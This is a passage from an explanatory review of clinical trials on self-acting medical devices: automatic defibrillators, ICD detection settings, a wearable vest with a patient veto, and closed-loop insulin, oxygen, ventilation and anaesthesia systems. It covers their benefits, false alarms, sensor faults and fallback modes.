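An AED can't help until someone finds the patient and fetches the device. The automatic external cardioverter-defibrillator, another hospital device, stays attached to the patient's chest by pads, monitors the rhythm continuously and can shock on its own. Martínez-Rubio and Barón-Esquivias describe a European trial in which it treated 35 sustained episodes among 117 patients. It took 14.4 seconds on average to give a shock and restored a normal rhythm every time. A third of the episodes happened in a heart-rhythm laboratory, where monitoring is much easier than on a ward where people walk about and eat.

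Ali and colleagues tested the device on such a ward in Atlanta. They randomly assigned 192 patients to ordinary monitoring, with a resuscitation team on call, or to the same care plus the device. They programmed it to wait 30 seconds before giving a single shock for a dangerous rhythm faster than 170 beats per minute.

In 3,655 hours of monitoring, the automatic device detected one dangerous rhythm, a sustained ventricular tachycardia. It gave the shock 47 seconds after the rhythm began and 17 seconds after the rhythm met the programmed criteria. Patients who had arrests outside the ward during the same months waited an average of 230 seconds for a shock. This comparison isn't randomised, because the control group had no arrests. Patients on a monitored ward also get help sooner. In an earlier study that Martínez-Rubio and Barón-Esquivias cite, the median time from collapse to shock was one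 minute on monitored wards and five minutes elsewhere. The automatic device would probably help most in unmonitored beds, where the Atlanta researchers didn't test it.

The shock in Atlanta stopped the tachycardia, but it came back ten seconds later. The device had already given its one programmed shock. The patient survived without brain damage, but the paper doesn't explain what ended the second episode.

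The paper also contradicts itself about inappropriate shocks. Its abstract reports none, but its results describe two. One patient received a shock while eating an apple. The device had detected fibrillation, but the ordinary ward monitor showed a normal rhythm. This patient's heart signal was weaker than the trial's minimum for enrollment. The other shock followed what the paper calls a deliberate action by the patient. Neither patient came to further harm, but two of the device's three shocks were inappropriate. Ten of the 95 patients in the device group had to stop using it, four of them because the pads came off in their sleep and set off the alarm.

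One recording from the European trial suggests that a faster shock isn't always better. Doctors had programmed the device to wait a minute before treating a tachycardia. The tachycardia stopped by itself after 24 seconds, and the device cancelled the shock.

### Implanted devices that treated too soon

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heart and treats a dangerous rhythm within seconds, without input from the patient. A doctor sets in advance how fast the heart must beat, and for how long, to trigger treatment. The doctor can also turn off the shocks, as some dying patients ask. The device can give a shock or try *antitachycardia pacing*, a short burst of small electrical pulses that often ends the fast rhythm.

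Doctors at first set ICDs to treat quickly, according to the review *Inappropriate ICD Shocks in Pediatric and Congenital Heart Disease Patients*. An *inappropriate shock* is one that the device gives for something other than a dangerous ventricular rhythm, such as electrical noise or a fast but less dangerous rhythm from the upper chambers. These shocks hurt, and the patient is often wide awake. Quick treatment also caused needless shocks for real ventricular tachycardias that would have stopped by themselves.

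The MADIT-RIT trial compared three ways of programming the device in 1,500 patients who had never had a dangerous ventricular rhythm. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* gives the settings:

| Heartbeats per minute | Conventional (514 patients) | High-rate (500) | Delayed (486) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 to 199 | Treat after 2.5 s | Monitor only | Treat after 60 s |
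| 200 to 249 | Treat after 1 s | Treat after 2.5 s | Treat after 12 s |
| 250 or more | Treat after 1 s | Treat after 2.5 s | Treat after 2.5 s |

The results below count patients who had each event at least once. "Treatment" includes both pacing and shocks.

| Outcome | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Inappropriate shock | 4% | 2% | 3% |
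| Appropriate treatment | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Appropriate shock | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Fainting | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Death | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

A hazard ratio compares how often an event happens over time in two groups. For inappropriate treatment, the ratio was 0.21 with the high-rate setting (95% interval 0.13 to 0.34) and 0.24 with the delayed setting (0.15 to 0.40), so both settings reduced such treatment by about three quarters or more. Nearly all of this reduction was in inappropriate pacing. The differences in inappropriate shocks were small enough to be due to chance. The review *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* gives 0.21 as the figure for shocks alone, which overstates the reduction in shocks.

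Death rates are harder to interpret. The high-rate setting had a hazard ratio of 0.45 (0.24 to 0.85), a statistically significant reduction. The delayed setting had a ratio of 0.56, but its interval of 0.30 to 1.02 included the possibility of no difference. The percentages correspond to about 34 deaths with conventional settings, 16 with the high-rate setting and 21 with the delayed one. A few more or fewer deaths would have changed these findings, and the American College of Cardiology calls the results hypothesis-generating.

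The fall in *appropriate* treatment is more surprising. Under conventional settings, 22% of patients were treated for a real ventricular rhythm, compared with 6% when the device waited longer. The patients who went without treatment didn't faint more often. Many of those rhythms must have stopped before the longer delay ended, so the conventional device had detected them correctly but treated them needlessly. Waiting allowed the device to check whether a rhythm persisted, which it couldn't determine from any analysis of the first second.

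Other studies found similar results with much shorter delays. In ADVANCE III, researchers randomly assigned 1,902 patients to devices that needed either 18 fast beats out of 24 or 30 out of 40 before treating. At 200 beats per minute, 18 beats take 5.4 seconds and 30 take 9. With the longer count, devices gave 37% fewer treatments, and patients neither fainted nor died significantly more often. The earlier PREPARE study used the longer count in 700 patients, along with other changes such as pacing before shocks. In the first year, 9% of them received a shock, compared with 17% of patients in previous trials. PREPARE is weaker evidence because it had no randomised control group, but it also found no increase in fainting from dangerous rhythms.

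The review *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* reports that meta-analyses of the randomised trials found fewer deaths with longer detection times. The reason is unclear. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* (Noordman, Rienstra and colleagues, 2023) notes that pacing can turn a stable tachycardia into a faster one or into fibrillation. Yet MADIT-RIT mostly reduced pacing, and a pooled analysis of 2,135 patients linked shocks, but not pacing, to higher mortality. In an older trial, MADIT II, patients who received inappropriate shocks had twice the risk of death, according to *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*. Shocks may damage the heart, but a failing heart also produces more of the rhythms that trigger a device.

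In an editorial quoted in Stuart's *AHA: Patients benefit with changes in ICD programming*, Bruce Wilkoff of the Cleveland Clinic concluded from MADIT-RIT that, as a general rule, doctors should wait for "certainty of detection" instead of favouring speed. He accepted that this would miss some important rhythms. Case reports describe patients whose devices left a slow tachycardia untreated until it caused heart failure or liver failure. However, *The Defibrillation Conundrum* reports that in a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only rhythms above 220 beats per minute, doctors attributed no deaths to the settings.

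In terms of the expected-loss formula, a few seconds of delay prevented many needless treatments and added very little harm. Researchers had to compare hundreds of patients with different settings to discover this. Supervising a single ICD would not have revealed it, because a treatment that ends a tachycardia looks like a success whether or not the patient needed it. Doctors could then change the limits, and *Temporal trends in the primary prevention of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator selection* (2026) describes higher thresholds and longer detection as contemporary practice.

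### A veto for the person wearing the vest

People who need protection for only a few weeks or months, for instance while recovering from a heart attack, can wear a defibrillator in a vest. The most widely studied model, ZOLL's LifeVest, cannot pace the heart out of a tachycardia as an implant can, so a shock is its only treatment. When it detects a dangerous rhythm, it vibrates, sounds a siren and warns bystanders. The wearer can hold off the shock by pressing two response buttons together. In the usual settings, the shock comes after 25 seconds for a rhythm above 200 beats per minute, or after 60 seconds for one above 150.

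This veto window works unusually well in principle because the button also tests whether the wearer needs a shock. Anyone who can press it is conscious, so their heart must still be pumping enough blood to the brain, while someone in fibrillation has collapsed and can't press it. The test also doesn't depend on the electrodes, so a wearer who feels well can stop the shock when sweat or movement causes a false reading of fibrillation.

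Wearers often use the buttons to stop a shock. *Protected risk stratification with the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator* (Veltmann, Winter and colleagues, 2020) reports on 781 European patients in the WEARIT-II-Europe registry. Ten patients received appropriate shocks for 13 episodes. Another 22 patients held off 47 shocks, of which 23 would have been for fast rhythms from the upper chambers and 24 for sustained ventricular tachycardias, in 12 patients. Wearers therefore stopped the shock in about two thirds of the sustained ventricular episodes. In the Heart Failure Optimization study, reported in *Therapy duration and improvement of ventricular function in de novo heart failure*, 24 of 1,300 patients had a sustained ventricular rhythm during the first 90 days. Seven of them received a shock, and the other 17 used the buttons to prevent one.

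The veto also prevents inappropriate shocks, but wearers have to put up with many false alarms. *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* (Dang, Lacour and colleagues, 2024) reports 3,019 false alarms among 134 patients in Berlin. Patients stopped 61% of them with the buttons, the rest ended by themselves, and nobody received an inappropriate shock. Fifty-six patients had no false alarms, while a few had a great many. Pressing the buttons repeatedly often made patients so anxious that their hearts raced. One patient stopped wearing the vest for fear of being mistaken for an assassin. Another stopped because of frequent false alarms and later died of sudden cardiac death.

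A button that lets patients stop a shock doesn't prevent every inappropriate one. In the Heart Failure Optimization study, nine patients received an inappropriate shock and seven received an appropriate one. Five of the nine had atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder of the heart's upper chambers, and in the other four the device had misread its signals.

A veto can also delay a shock that the wearer turns out to need. *Heart Rate Threshold Settings for Ventricular Tachycardia in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-defibrillators* (Ringquist, Bianco and Tung, 2026), a study from ZOLL and a Boston hospital, examined 676 LifeVest wearers who received an appropriate shock in 2021 or 2022.

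| | Tachycardia of 150 to 170 beats per minute | Tachycardia above 170 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 103 | 573 |
| Pressed the buttons | 36% | 24% |
| Median time to shock without the buttons | 67 s | 33 s |
| Median time to shock with the buttons | 117 s | 83 s |
| Lost consciousness | 30% | 50% |

At either speed, patients who used the buttons received the shock about 50 seconds later than those who didn't. This delay doesn't show that the veto harmed them, because someone able to press a button was presumably tolerating the rhythm, and the study doesn't compare survival with and without button use. The study also includes only people who eventually received a shock, so it leaves out cases where the veto succeeded because the patient pressed the buttons until the tachycardia stopped.

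A patient who does not press the buttons may still be conscious. Half the patients with the faster rhythm lost consciousness and only 24% used the buttons, so at least a quarter seem to have stayed conscious and let the device shock them. Some may have wanted the shock, while others may have been too frightened or confused to respond.

Ringquist and colleagues recommend considering a detection threshold of 150 beats per minute, the LifeVest's default, while a competitor's vest uses 170. They argue that a higher threshold might have delayed or prevented treatment for the 103 patients with slower rhythms, 31 of whom lost consciousness. But they had no figures for inappropriate shocks or the total number of wearers, so they couldn't weigh the benefit of a low threshold against the false alarms and shocks it causes.

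### Shocks that work and patients who die anyway

Counting each successful shock as a life saved can overstate the vest's benefit. In VEST, the only randomised trial of the vest, researchers gave it to 1,524 people who had recently had a heart attack and whose hearts were pumping poorly. Twenty received appropriate shocks and nine inappropriate ones, but *Smart Wearables for Cardiac Monitoring* reports that the vest group did not have significantly fewer deaths from dangerous rhythms than the control group.

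*Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026) reports that every shock for a dangerous rhythm stopped it at first, but six of the 20 patients died within 90 days. Of the 48 people in the vest group who died, only 12 were wearing the vest when they died or when the fatal event began. The trial's reviewers attributed nine of those 12 deaths to a dangerous rhythm. The vest had successfully shocked four of the nine patients before they relapsed and died. It had recorded no treatable rhythm in the other five, so the reviewers may have got the cause of those deaths wrong.

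The vest only works on people who wear it, and a later analysis of VEST counted patients only up to the last day they wore it. It found a hazard ratio of 0.38 for death from a dangerous rhythm and 0.25 for death from any cause. The vest can only prevent deaths from dangerous rhythms, so it is unlikely to explain the larger reduction in deaths from any cause. A likelier explanation is that healthier or more careful patients kept wearing it, while some of the sickest took it off in hospital. De Sensi and colleagues also dispute the common view that VEST patients wore the vest carelessly. Median wear time was 18 hours a day because the trial recorded zero hours for people who had stopped wearing it. Those still using it wore it for about 23 hours a day.

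SCD-PROTECT, a German study of 19,598 wearers, is far larger but had no control group. During about two months of use, 1.3% of patients received at least one appropriate treatment, much as in VEST, and 0.5% received an inappropriate shock. During use, 0.8% died, compared with 3.1% of the vest group in VEST. De Sensi and colleagues take this as a sign that many of the German patients were doing fairly well anyway. But the two studies may be closer than these rates suggest, because only 12 of the 1,524 people in VEST's vest group, also 0.8%, died while wearing the vest.

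Two trials, DINAMIT and IRIS, tested implantable cardioverter-defibrillators (ICDs) given soon after a heart attack. In DINAMIT, 12 patients with an ICD and 29 without one died from dangerous heart rhythms, but more patients with an ICD died from other causes, which offset the difference. In IRIS, 116 patients with an ICD and 117 without one died. A badly damaged heart can fail in several ways, and a defibrillator prevents only one of them. Other trials have found that ICDs prolong life in patients with longer-standing heart disease, so the result depends on which patients doctors choose.

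De Sensi and colleagues illustrate the cost by assuming a rent of €3,000 a month and one appropriate treatment per 100 patients a month, which comes to €300,000 per treatment. At the treatment rate in SCD-PROTECT, where patients wore the vest for about two months, it would be closer to €460,000. They accept that the vest reliably stops dangerous rhythms, but their main complaint is that doctors prescribe it to many people whose risk is too low for it to make much difference.

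### Asking the patient by phone

Noordman and colleagues propose giving people with implanted defibrillators (ICDs) a veto like the one on the vest. Before treating, the ICD would send a signal to the patient's phone or smartwatch, which would sound an alarm. If the patient pressed a button to hold off the treatment, the app would prompt them again every ten seconds for the first minute, every minute for the next nine, and every five minutes for the following hour. The intervals would be shorter for faster rhythms. Above a certain heart rate, the device could treat the patient even if they pressed the button.

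A watch could also estimate blood pressure, which would show whether the heart was still pumping properly even if the patient didn't answer. Doctors might then be willing to program the ICD to respond to slower tachycardias than it does now. A warning before a shock would give the patient time to climb down from a ladder or stop the car.

The proposal is hypothetical, and Noordman and colleagues want a randomised trial before anyone relies on it. They suggest that patients who don't press the button would be no worse off than they are now. That is true only if the warning fits within the time the device already spends confirming the rhythm. Modern ICDs give most treatments within ten seconds, so a separate ten-second warning would roughly double the wait for a patient in fibrillation, who could not respond to the warning anyway.

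Patients would always need to keep the phone or watch with them. An alarm could distract a driver, and some people would find it frightening to decide whether their own heart needed treatment. A bystander might press the button while the patient lay unconscious. Noordman and colleagues suggest voice recognition rather than a fingerprint lock, because someone who meant harm could press the patient's finger to the screen. They consider security one of the largest obstacles, because a criminal who hacked the app might be able to withhold a shock remotely.

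## Trials of devices that adjust insulin, oxygen, ventilation and anaesthesia by themselves

*Closed-loop devices* measure a bodily variable and adjust treatment by themselves to keep it in range. Some insulin pumps do this, and hospitals have devices that control the oxygen premature babies breathe, the settings of a ventilator and the drugs that keep a patient unconscious during surgery. A defibrillator may go for years without acting, but an insulin pump that adjusts the dose every five minutes acts 288 times a day, far too often for anyone to approve each adjustment. One wrong adjustment usually does little harm, but a long run of them in the same direction can be dangerous.

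### Why slow insulin is hard to control

The loop starts with a reading from the sensor. Software filters out noise and estimates how high blood sugar is and where it is heading. The *controller*, a set of rules or equations, compares the estimate with a target and calculates a dose, which the pump delivers. Insulin under the skin takes an hour or so to reach its full effect and keeps working for several hours more. During that time, each new reading starts the cycle again.

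Suppose a wearer's blood sugar is 220 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the target is 120, and one unit of insulin eventually lowers it by 50. The right dose is two units. A controller that used only the latest reading would give two units, still read 220 five minutes later, and give two more. After four readings it would have delivered eight units, enough to lower blood sugar by 400, which is more than the wearer has. The remedy is to subtract the insulin that has yet to act:

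dose = (current reading − target) / fall per unit − insulin still to act

With this rule, the controller gives two units at the first reading and nothing at the next three. The figures are invented and real controllers are more complex, but they all have to solve this problem. Over-correction is the main hazard because a pump can stop delivering insulin but can't remove what is already under the skin.

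Controllers for other drugs also have to allow for delay. The review *Robotic Anesthesia* describes a propofol controller that accounts for both the time needed to average the brain signal and the time the anaesthetic takes to reach its peak effect.

Meals make the insulin problem worse because food can raise blood sugar faster than injected insulin lowers it. A controller that waits for the rise responds too late, and if it catches up with a large dose, much of that insulin will still be working after the body has absorbed the food. *Hybrid* systems therefore ask the wearer to announce each meal, usually by entering the grams of carbohydrate, so that the insulin can start working sooner. The wearer is mainly supplying information that the sensor can't yet detect, rather than approving a dose.

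Some experimental pumps also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar, so they can partly reverse the effect of too much insulin. Healio's *Bihormonal artificial pancreas system improves time in range reduces hypoglycemia* (2021) reports a randomised trial in which 23 adults used such a pump and, in a separate period, a pump they managed themselves. Both low and high blood sugar were less common with the automatic pump.

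### From stopping insulin to adjusting it

The simplest automatic insulin pumps can only stop delivery. The ASPIRE In-Home trial, published in 2013, tested this type of pump in 247 people with type 1 diabetes and a record of low blood sugar at night. Everyone wore a pump and a glucose sensor for three months. In one group, the pump also stopped the insulin for up to two hours when the sensor reading fell to a set threshold. The wearer could restart it sooner, which put them on the loop, at least when awake.

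People with the automatic stop had 1.5 night-time episodes of low blood sugar a week, compared with 2.2 in the control group. A combined measure of how low their sugar went and for how long was 37.5% smaller. The control group had four severe episodes and the automatic-stop group had none, but these numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. Average blood sugar over the three months was practically the same in both groups, so although some of the stops must have been needless, they did no harm that this measure could detect.

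People using the pump still had low blood sugar on more than one night a week, partly because the pump acted only once their blood sugar was already low. Later pumps stop delivering insulin when they predict a low. With both kinds, the wearer still has to manage high blood sugar, meals and exercise.

Hybrid systems also increase the insulin dose when blood sugar is high. Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) led the best-known trial of one, the *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (iDCL). They randomly assigned 168 people, two to one, to a hybrid system or to a sensor and an ordinary pump. The main measure was *time in range*, the share of the day with blood sugar between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

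Time in range rose from 61% to 71% with the hybrid system and stayed at 59% without it. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or more than two and a half hours a day. Time below 70 also fell by about 13 minutes a day relative to the control group. Neither group had a severe low. One person in the hybrid group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid caused by a lack of insulin, after the tubing that carries insulin into the body failed, a fault that a controller can't correct by ordering more insulin.

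Results in daily life look similar. In *Real-world evidence on the CamAPS FX hybrid closed-loop system*, Boughton analysed data from 35,714 people who used another hybrid system in 2024. Their median time in range was 69.6%. The analysis included only people who had at least 60 days of sensor data and used the automatic mode at least 30% of the time, so it excluded anyone who quickly gave up.

### Doing without the meal announcement

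Hybrid insulin systems depend on users to announce meals and estimate the carbohydrate in them correctly. The systematic review *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* notes that users often misjudge the amount or fail to enter it.

Manufacturers and researchers call a system that needs no announcements *fully closed*, though the term is disputed. Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026), in *Fully closed-loop systems*, note that some people reserve it for systems that need no input at all, and others also require that no human oversees the system. A system that doses for unannounced meals may still need input about exercise. When they wrote, in January 2026, no regulator had cleared a commercial system for use without meal announcements, so people who wanted one had to use open-source software built by patients and their families. One of the review's contributors works on that software,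 which is a reason to treat their enthusiasm with a little caution.

The clearest comparison with hybrid systems is the CLOSE IT trial, because it used the same software in both groups. In *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement* (Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026), adults with type 1 diabetes used an open-source system and announced their meals for 12 weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned 36 people to stop announcing meals and 37 to continue for another 12 weeks. At the end, time in range was 66% without announcements and 69% with them. After adjustment for earlier results, it was 2.2 percentage points lower without announcements (95% interval from 6.2 points lower to 1.7 points higher).

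A conference abstract, *Closed Loop Open SourcE In Type 1 diabetes trial (CLOSE IT)*, reports that the researchers decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 7 percentage points as "non-inferior". The interval just excluded a loss that large. Seven points is about 100 minutes a day, which some wearers would consider a lot. The most likely loss, about half an hour a day, seems acceptable in exchange for never counting carbohydrate again. Time with low blood sugar did not differ significantly between the groups.

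An earlier head-to-head trial found a similar gap but led to the opposite conclusion. *Fully closed-loop insulin delivery not yet a match for precise carb counting* (McDermid, 2021) describes a fully closed system that gave insulin together with pramlintide, a drug that slows the emptying of the stomach. Over 24 hours, time in range was 74.3%, compared with 78.1% for a hybrid system, and the researchers could not show non-inferiority. Together, the two trials suggest that removing meal announcements lowers time in range by a few percentage points for users who announce meals carefully, but might make no difference, or even help, for users who forget.

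Lal and colleagues describe a camp where 16 adolescents each spent three days entering carbohydrate amounts, three days announcing meals roughly and three days announcing nothing. Average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% in all three modes. Time below 54 mg/dL was about 1% when they entered carbohydrate amounts and zero in the other two modes. But camp staff plan the meals and watch everyone, and nine days is very short.

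Exercise remains difficult for fully automated insulin systems. Type1Better's *Can insulin delivery be fully automated?* summarises FCL@Home, a 2025 trial that compared a fully automated system with people's usual care, which was a hybrid system for some and a pump without automation for others. Participants aged 14 to 60 used the new system under supervision for five days and then at home for a week. They gave themselves no meal doses, and their time in range was 6 percentage points higher than with usual care, mostly because they had fewer high readings at night. During 82 supervised exercise sessions, however, low blood sugar interrupted the workout 16 times. The participant had to take sugar each time, because the system delivered only insulin and could stop delivery but not raise blood sugar. Blood sugar did not fall below 54 mg/dL in any of these episodes.

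Severe over-correction after meals doesn't appear in these results, although the delay makes it an obvious risk. Designers have probably avoided it by making the controllers cautious, which leaves blood sugar high for longer after eating. That would fit the small loss in CLOSE IT.

People with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies usually still make some insulin, may be easier to treat. The review *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a crossover trial in 26 people on dialysis. Their blood sugar was in the target range 52.8% of the time with a fully closed-loop system and 37.7% of the time with conventional insulin therapy. The one episode of severe low blood sugar in the closed-loop period happened while the algorithm wasn't running.

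Hospital Management reports that 36 adults with type 2 diabetes kept their glucose in the target range 64% of the time with a fully closed system from Insulet, a pump manufacturer, which was 12% better than before. That small feasibility study can't show how the system compares with good alternatives. Insulet has since begun a randomised trial with up to 350 participants, according to Close Concerns' *Insulet initiates EVOLVE pivotal trial for fully closed-loop AID in T2D*. For type 1 diabetes, a Dutch trial followed 243 people for 12 months to compare a fully closed insulin and glucagon system with injections or a hybrid system. CenterWatch's *Dual Hormone Closed Loop in Type 1 Diabetes* lists the trial as completed.

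Time in range is a measure of blood sugar that matters mainly because years of high blood sugar damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves. None of these trials lasted long enough to measure that damage. In some cases they did find fewer episodes of low blood sugar, which affect the wearer immediately.

### Steadier readings, similar patients

Hospital trials can also measure death and organ damage, which are common enough in intensive care to count within weeks. Three large trials published in 2026 compared automatic control with adjustment by staff.

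Franz, Maiwald and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes*, studied infants born before 28 weeks of pregnancy. Too little oxygen can kill or injure these babies, and too much can damage their lungs and blind them. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports the ACTiVE trial of a ventilator that adjusts its own settings for critically ill adults. Critical Care Reviews' *Autonomous Oxygen Titration for Maintaining Normoxemia in Acutely Ill Adults* (2026) gives a detailed account of a third trial, in which a device adjusted oxygen for adults on ordinary wards and in intensive care.

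| Trial | Measured variable, automatic vs manual | Outcome for patients, automatic vs manual |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen, 1,082 premature infants | Earlier trials found more time in range | Death or a serious complication: 39% vs 41% |
| Ventilation, 1,201 adults | Ventilation in a "critical" zone: 26.9% vs 45.0%, in the 13% of patients with enough data | Death within 28 days: 37.2% vs 36.5% |
| Oxygen, 300 adults | Time in range: 85% vs 63% | Respiratory failure: 9% vs 7%; death in hospital: 2.6% vs 3.4% |

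The devices controlled what they measured better than people did, but patient outcomes were about the same. None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant.

One possible reason is that the trials were too small. The protocol for Franz and colleagues' trial, *Effects of closed-loop automatic control of the inspiratory fraction of oxygen (FiO2-C)*, called for 2,340 infants, but they stopped early because they couldn't recruit enough. Their result is compatible with anything from 35% lower odds of a bad outcome to 24% higher odds. The adult oxygen trial had only nine deaths, too few to show much about mortality.

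A second reason is that the device mostly reduced the time adults spent with too much oxygen in their blood, which may do them little harm over three days. With manual control, they spent 29% of the time with too much oxygen and only 3.6% with too little. The device cut these figures to 9% and 2%. It did better because it adjusted the flow continuously, while ward staff checked patients every four to eight hours.

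Staff in these trials also gave unusually good care. In ACTiVE, staff treating the control group had strict rules for protecting the lungs and assessed at least three times a day whether patients could manage with less support. NEJM Clinician notes that earlier studies, which did find shorter ventilation with closed-loop systems, were mostly small or took place where practice varied. A machine that applies a good protocol consistently will improve little on staff who already do so. It might help much more in a hospital with fewer staff, but ACTiVE took place in the Netherlands and Switzerland and did not test this.

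The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE* reports that 16.0% of patients in the automatic group and 21.1% in the manual group had a severe lack of oxygen. Fewer patients in the automatic group needed rescue treatment, such as being turned onto their front. Neither difference remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. These results are a reason to run another trial in patients with diseased lungs, since about a quarter of those in ACTiVE needed a ventilator because of a neurological problem.

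Averages can also hide differences between devices. The infant trial used three models of ventilator. LMU Klinikum's *Automated ventilation systems in neonatology* (2026) says that the model the hospital uses reduced dangerous lung complications by 35%. Across all three models, chronic lung disease affected 21% of infants with automatic control and 23% without, so if the hospital means the same complication, the other two can't have helped much. The ventilators use different algorithms, so a real difference is plausible. But the claim comes from the hospital's own press release, and one of three devices may look good by chance. Franz and colleagues advise testing each algorithm before routine use.

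The strongest argument for automatic oxygen control in premature babies may be that it saves nurses time. Staff at LMU Klinikum no longer have to readjust the oxygen whenever an alarm sounds, and the trial found no evidence of harm to the babies. In a separate cohort study, Salverda found no significant difference in development at age two after a hospital made automatic control standard. If outcomes are equal, automatic control still has the benefit of freeing nurses to notice other things, although neither study measured what they noticed.

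### Keeping an anaesthetised brain at fifty

Closed-loop anaesthesia has been tested in more trials, but its target is less certain. These systems usually measure the *bispectral index*, a score that a monitor calculates from the brain's electrical activity. A score under 40 suggests very deep anaesthesia and one over 60 suggests light anaesthesia, so controllers often aim for 50.

Eichhorn (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 17 trials with 1,898 patients, *Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia*. Automatic systems increased the time near the target by 17.6%. Patients spent less time too deeply anaesthetised and no more time too lightly anaesthetised, and staff could remove the breathing tube sooner. The meta-analysis concludes that the systems have a "superior safety profile", but that conclusion requires evidence that keeping the bispectral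 index, a measure of anaesthetic depth, at its target protects patients. Researchers in 21 Chinese hospitals began *Bispectral Index-guided Anesthesia for Older Patients Having Noncardiac Surgery* (2025) because robust evidence of better outcomes was lacking even when anaesthetists used the index to adjust the drugs by hand.

One small trial, posted on Research Square, tested patients' thinking before and after surgery. The 90 patients, all aged 60 or over, had either manual anaesthesia or closed-loop control with an anaesthesiologist ready to override it. On a 30-point test, the manual group's average was one point lower a week after surgery than before, while the automatic group's didn't change. That is promising, but separate controllers managed the anaesthetic, fluids and ventilation at the same time, so the trial can't show which of them helped.

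*Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* tested automatic control of three drugs, which keep patients unconscious, relieve pain and relax muscles. All three effects were adequate for 87% of the operation with automatic control and 65% with manual control. Adverse events affected 54 patients in the automatic group and all 60 in the manual group. Because nearly every patient had an adverse event, most of the events must have been minor, so this outcome is a poor measure of serious harm.

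### A good reading from a bad sensor

As a safeguard, each patient in the adult oxygen trial wore two fingertip oxygen sensors, usually on opposite hands. One controlled the device and the other belonged to the hospital. Automatic control increased time in the target oxygen range by 28 percentage points when measured by the device's sensor, but by 14 when measured by the hospital's.

Both figures favour the device, but the gap is expected with feedback control, because a controller keeps its own sensor's reading on target, including any error in that reading. If the sensor reads two points too high, the controller will hold the patient two points too low while its record shows the patient on target. Closed-loop insulin trials have the same problem when they use one sensor both to run the pump and to measure success.

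Sometimes the error is large. While one patient slept, a poor signal led the device to raise the oxygen to its maximum of 15 litres a minute, and the patient later had a nosebleed. The investigators then required humidified oxygen above 8 litres a minute, which makes a false increase less harmful without making it less likely.

In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors could give falsely low glucose readings for long periods, and said it had reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected. The warning covered all wearers, including many without an automatic pump. An automatic pump stops insulin when it receives a falsely low reading, and the wearer, seeing the same number, may eat sugar. The person and the pump then make the same mistake, which tends to happen when two checks rely on the same evidence.

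A fault in an accessory can also stop treatment. In 2024 the FDA announced the recall of a version of Tandem's iPhone app for the t:slim X2, the pump used in the iDCL trial. The app could crash and restart repeatedly, and the extra wireless traffic drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin. Tandem had 224 reports of injuries by mid-April. A diagram of the critical path would have left out the app, because the pump didn't need it to control insulin.

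Franz and colleagues reported four serious software incidents in the trial of 539 infants, without apparent harm. Although the incidents were few, a hospital should still want to know whether a nurse or the machine detected them.

### What happens when the automatic mode stops

A *fallback mode* is what a device does when it can no longer control treatment automatically. If sensor readings stop arriving, a hybrid insulin system typically goes back to delivering a preset background rate. It then works as an ordinary pump, and its wearer has to check their blood sugar, correct it by hand, and find and fix the fault, which may mean replacing the sensor or the tube. If this happens at night, the wearer has to wake up first, so treatment again depends on a person responding.

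The preset rate is a sensible compromise, because stopping all insulin would lead to ketoacidosis within hours, and continuing a large automatic dose without readings could cause severely low blood sugar. It works best when blood sugar was already steady. Lal and colleagues warn that a gap in sensor data is particularly troublesome just before or during a steep rise. They also note that some commercial systems switch to a limited or manual mode, or require a calibration, when blood sugar stays high. Those systems hand control back to the user when it is already going badly, as Bainbridge described in process plants.

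Lal and colleagues describe the stages from a plain pump to full automation, and at every stage the user has to deal with equipment failure. Someone who had not counted carbohydrate for two years would have to resume counting while tired and with a failed sensor. The period without meal announcements in CLOSE IT lasted 12 weeks and came straight after 12 weeks of practice, so the trial couldn't test how quickly people lose that skill.

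According to Close Concerns' *ATTD 2026 Day #4 Highlights* (2026), the makers of the MiniMed pump found the best time in range among users who set their low-sugar alarm at 50 to 60 mg/dL, and asked users to "trust the system". One explanation is that people whose alarms sound earlier eat sugar to treat a fall that the pump is already correcting, and their blood sugar then rises too high. Another is that people with steady blood sugar choose lower alarm settings. Even if the first explanation is right, a later alarm leaves users less time to respond if the pump fails.

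Hospitals have staff awake to respond to an alarm, but the alarm has to reach them. The adult oxygen device sounded its alarm only in the patient's room and couldn't send it to the central monitoring station, so the trial kept the hospital's own sensor connected to that station. A ward that bought the device to reduce nurses' visits, and didn't use the second sensor, would have fewer people nearby to hear the alarm.

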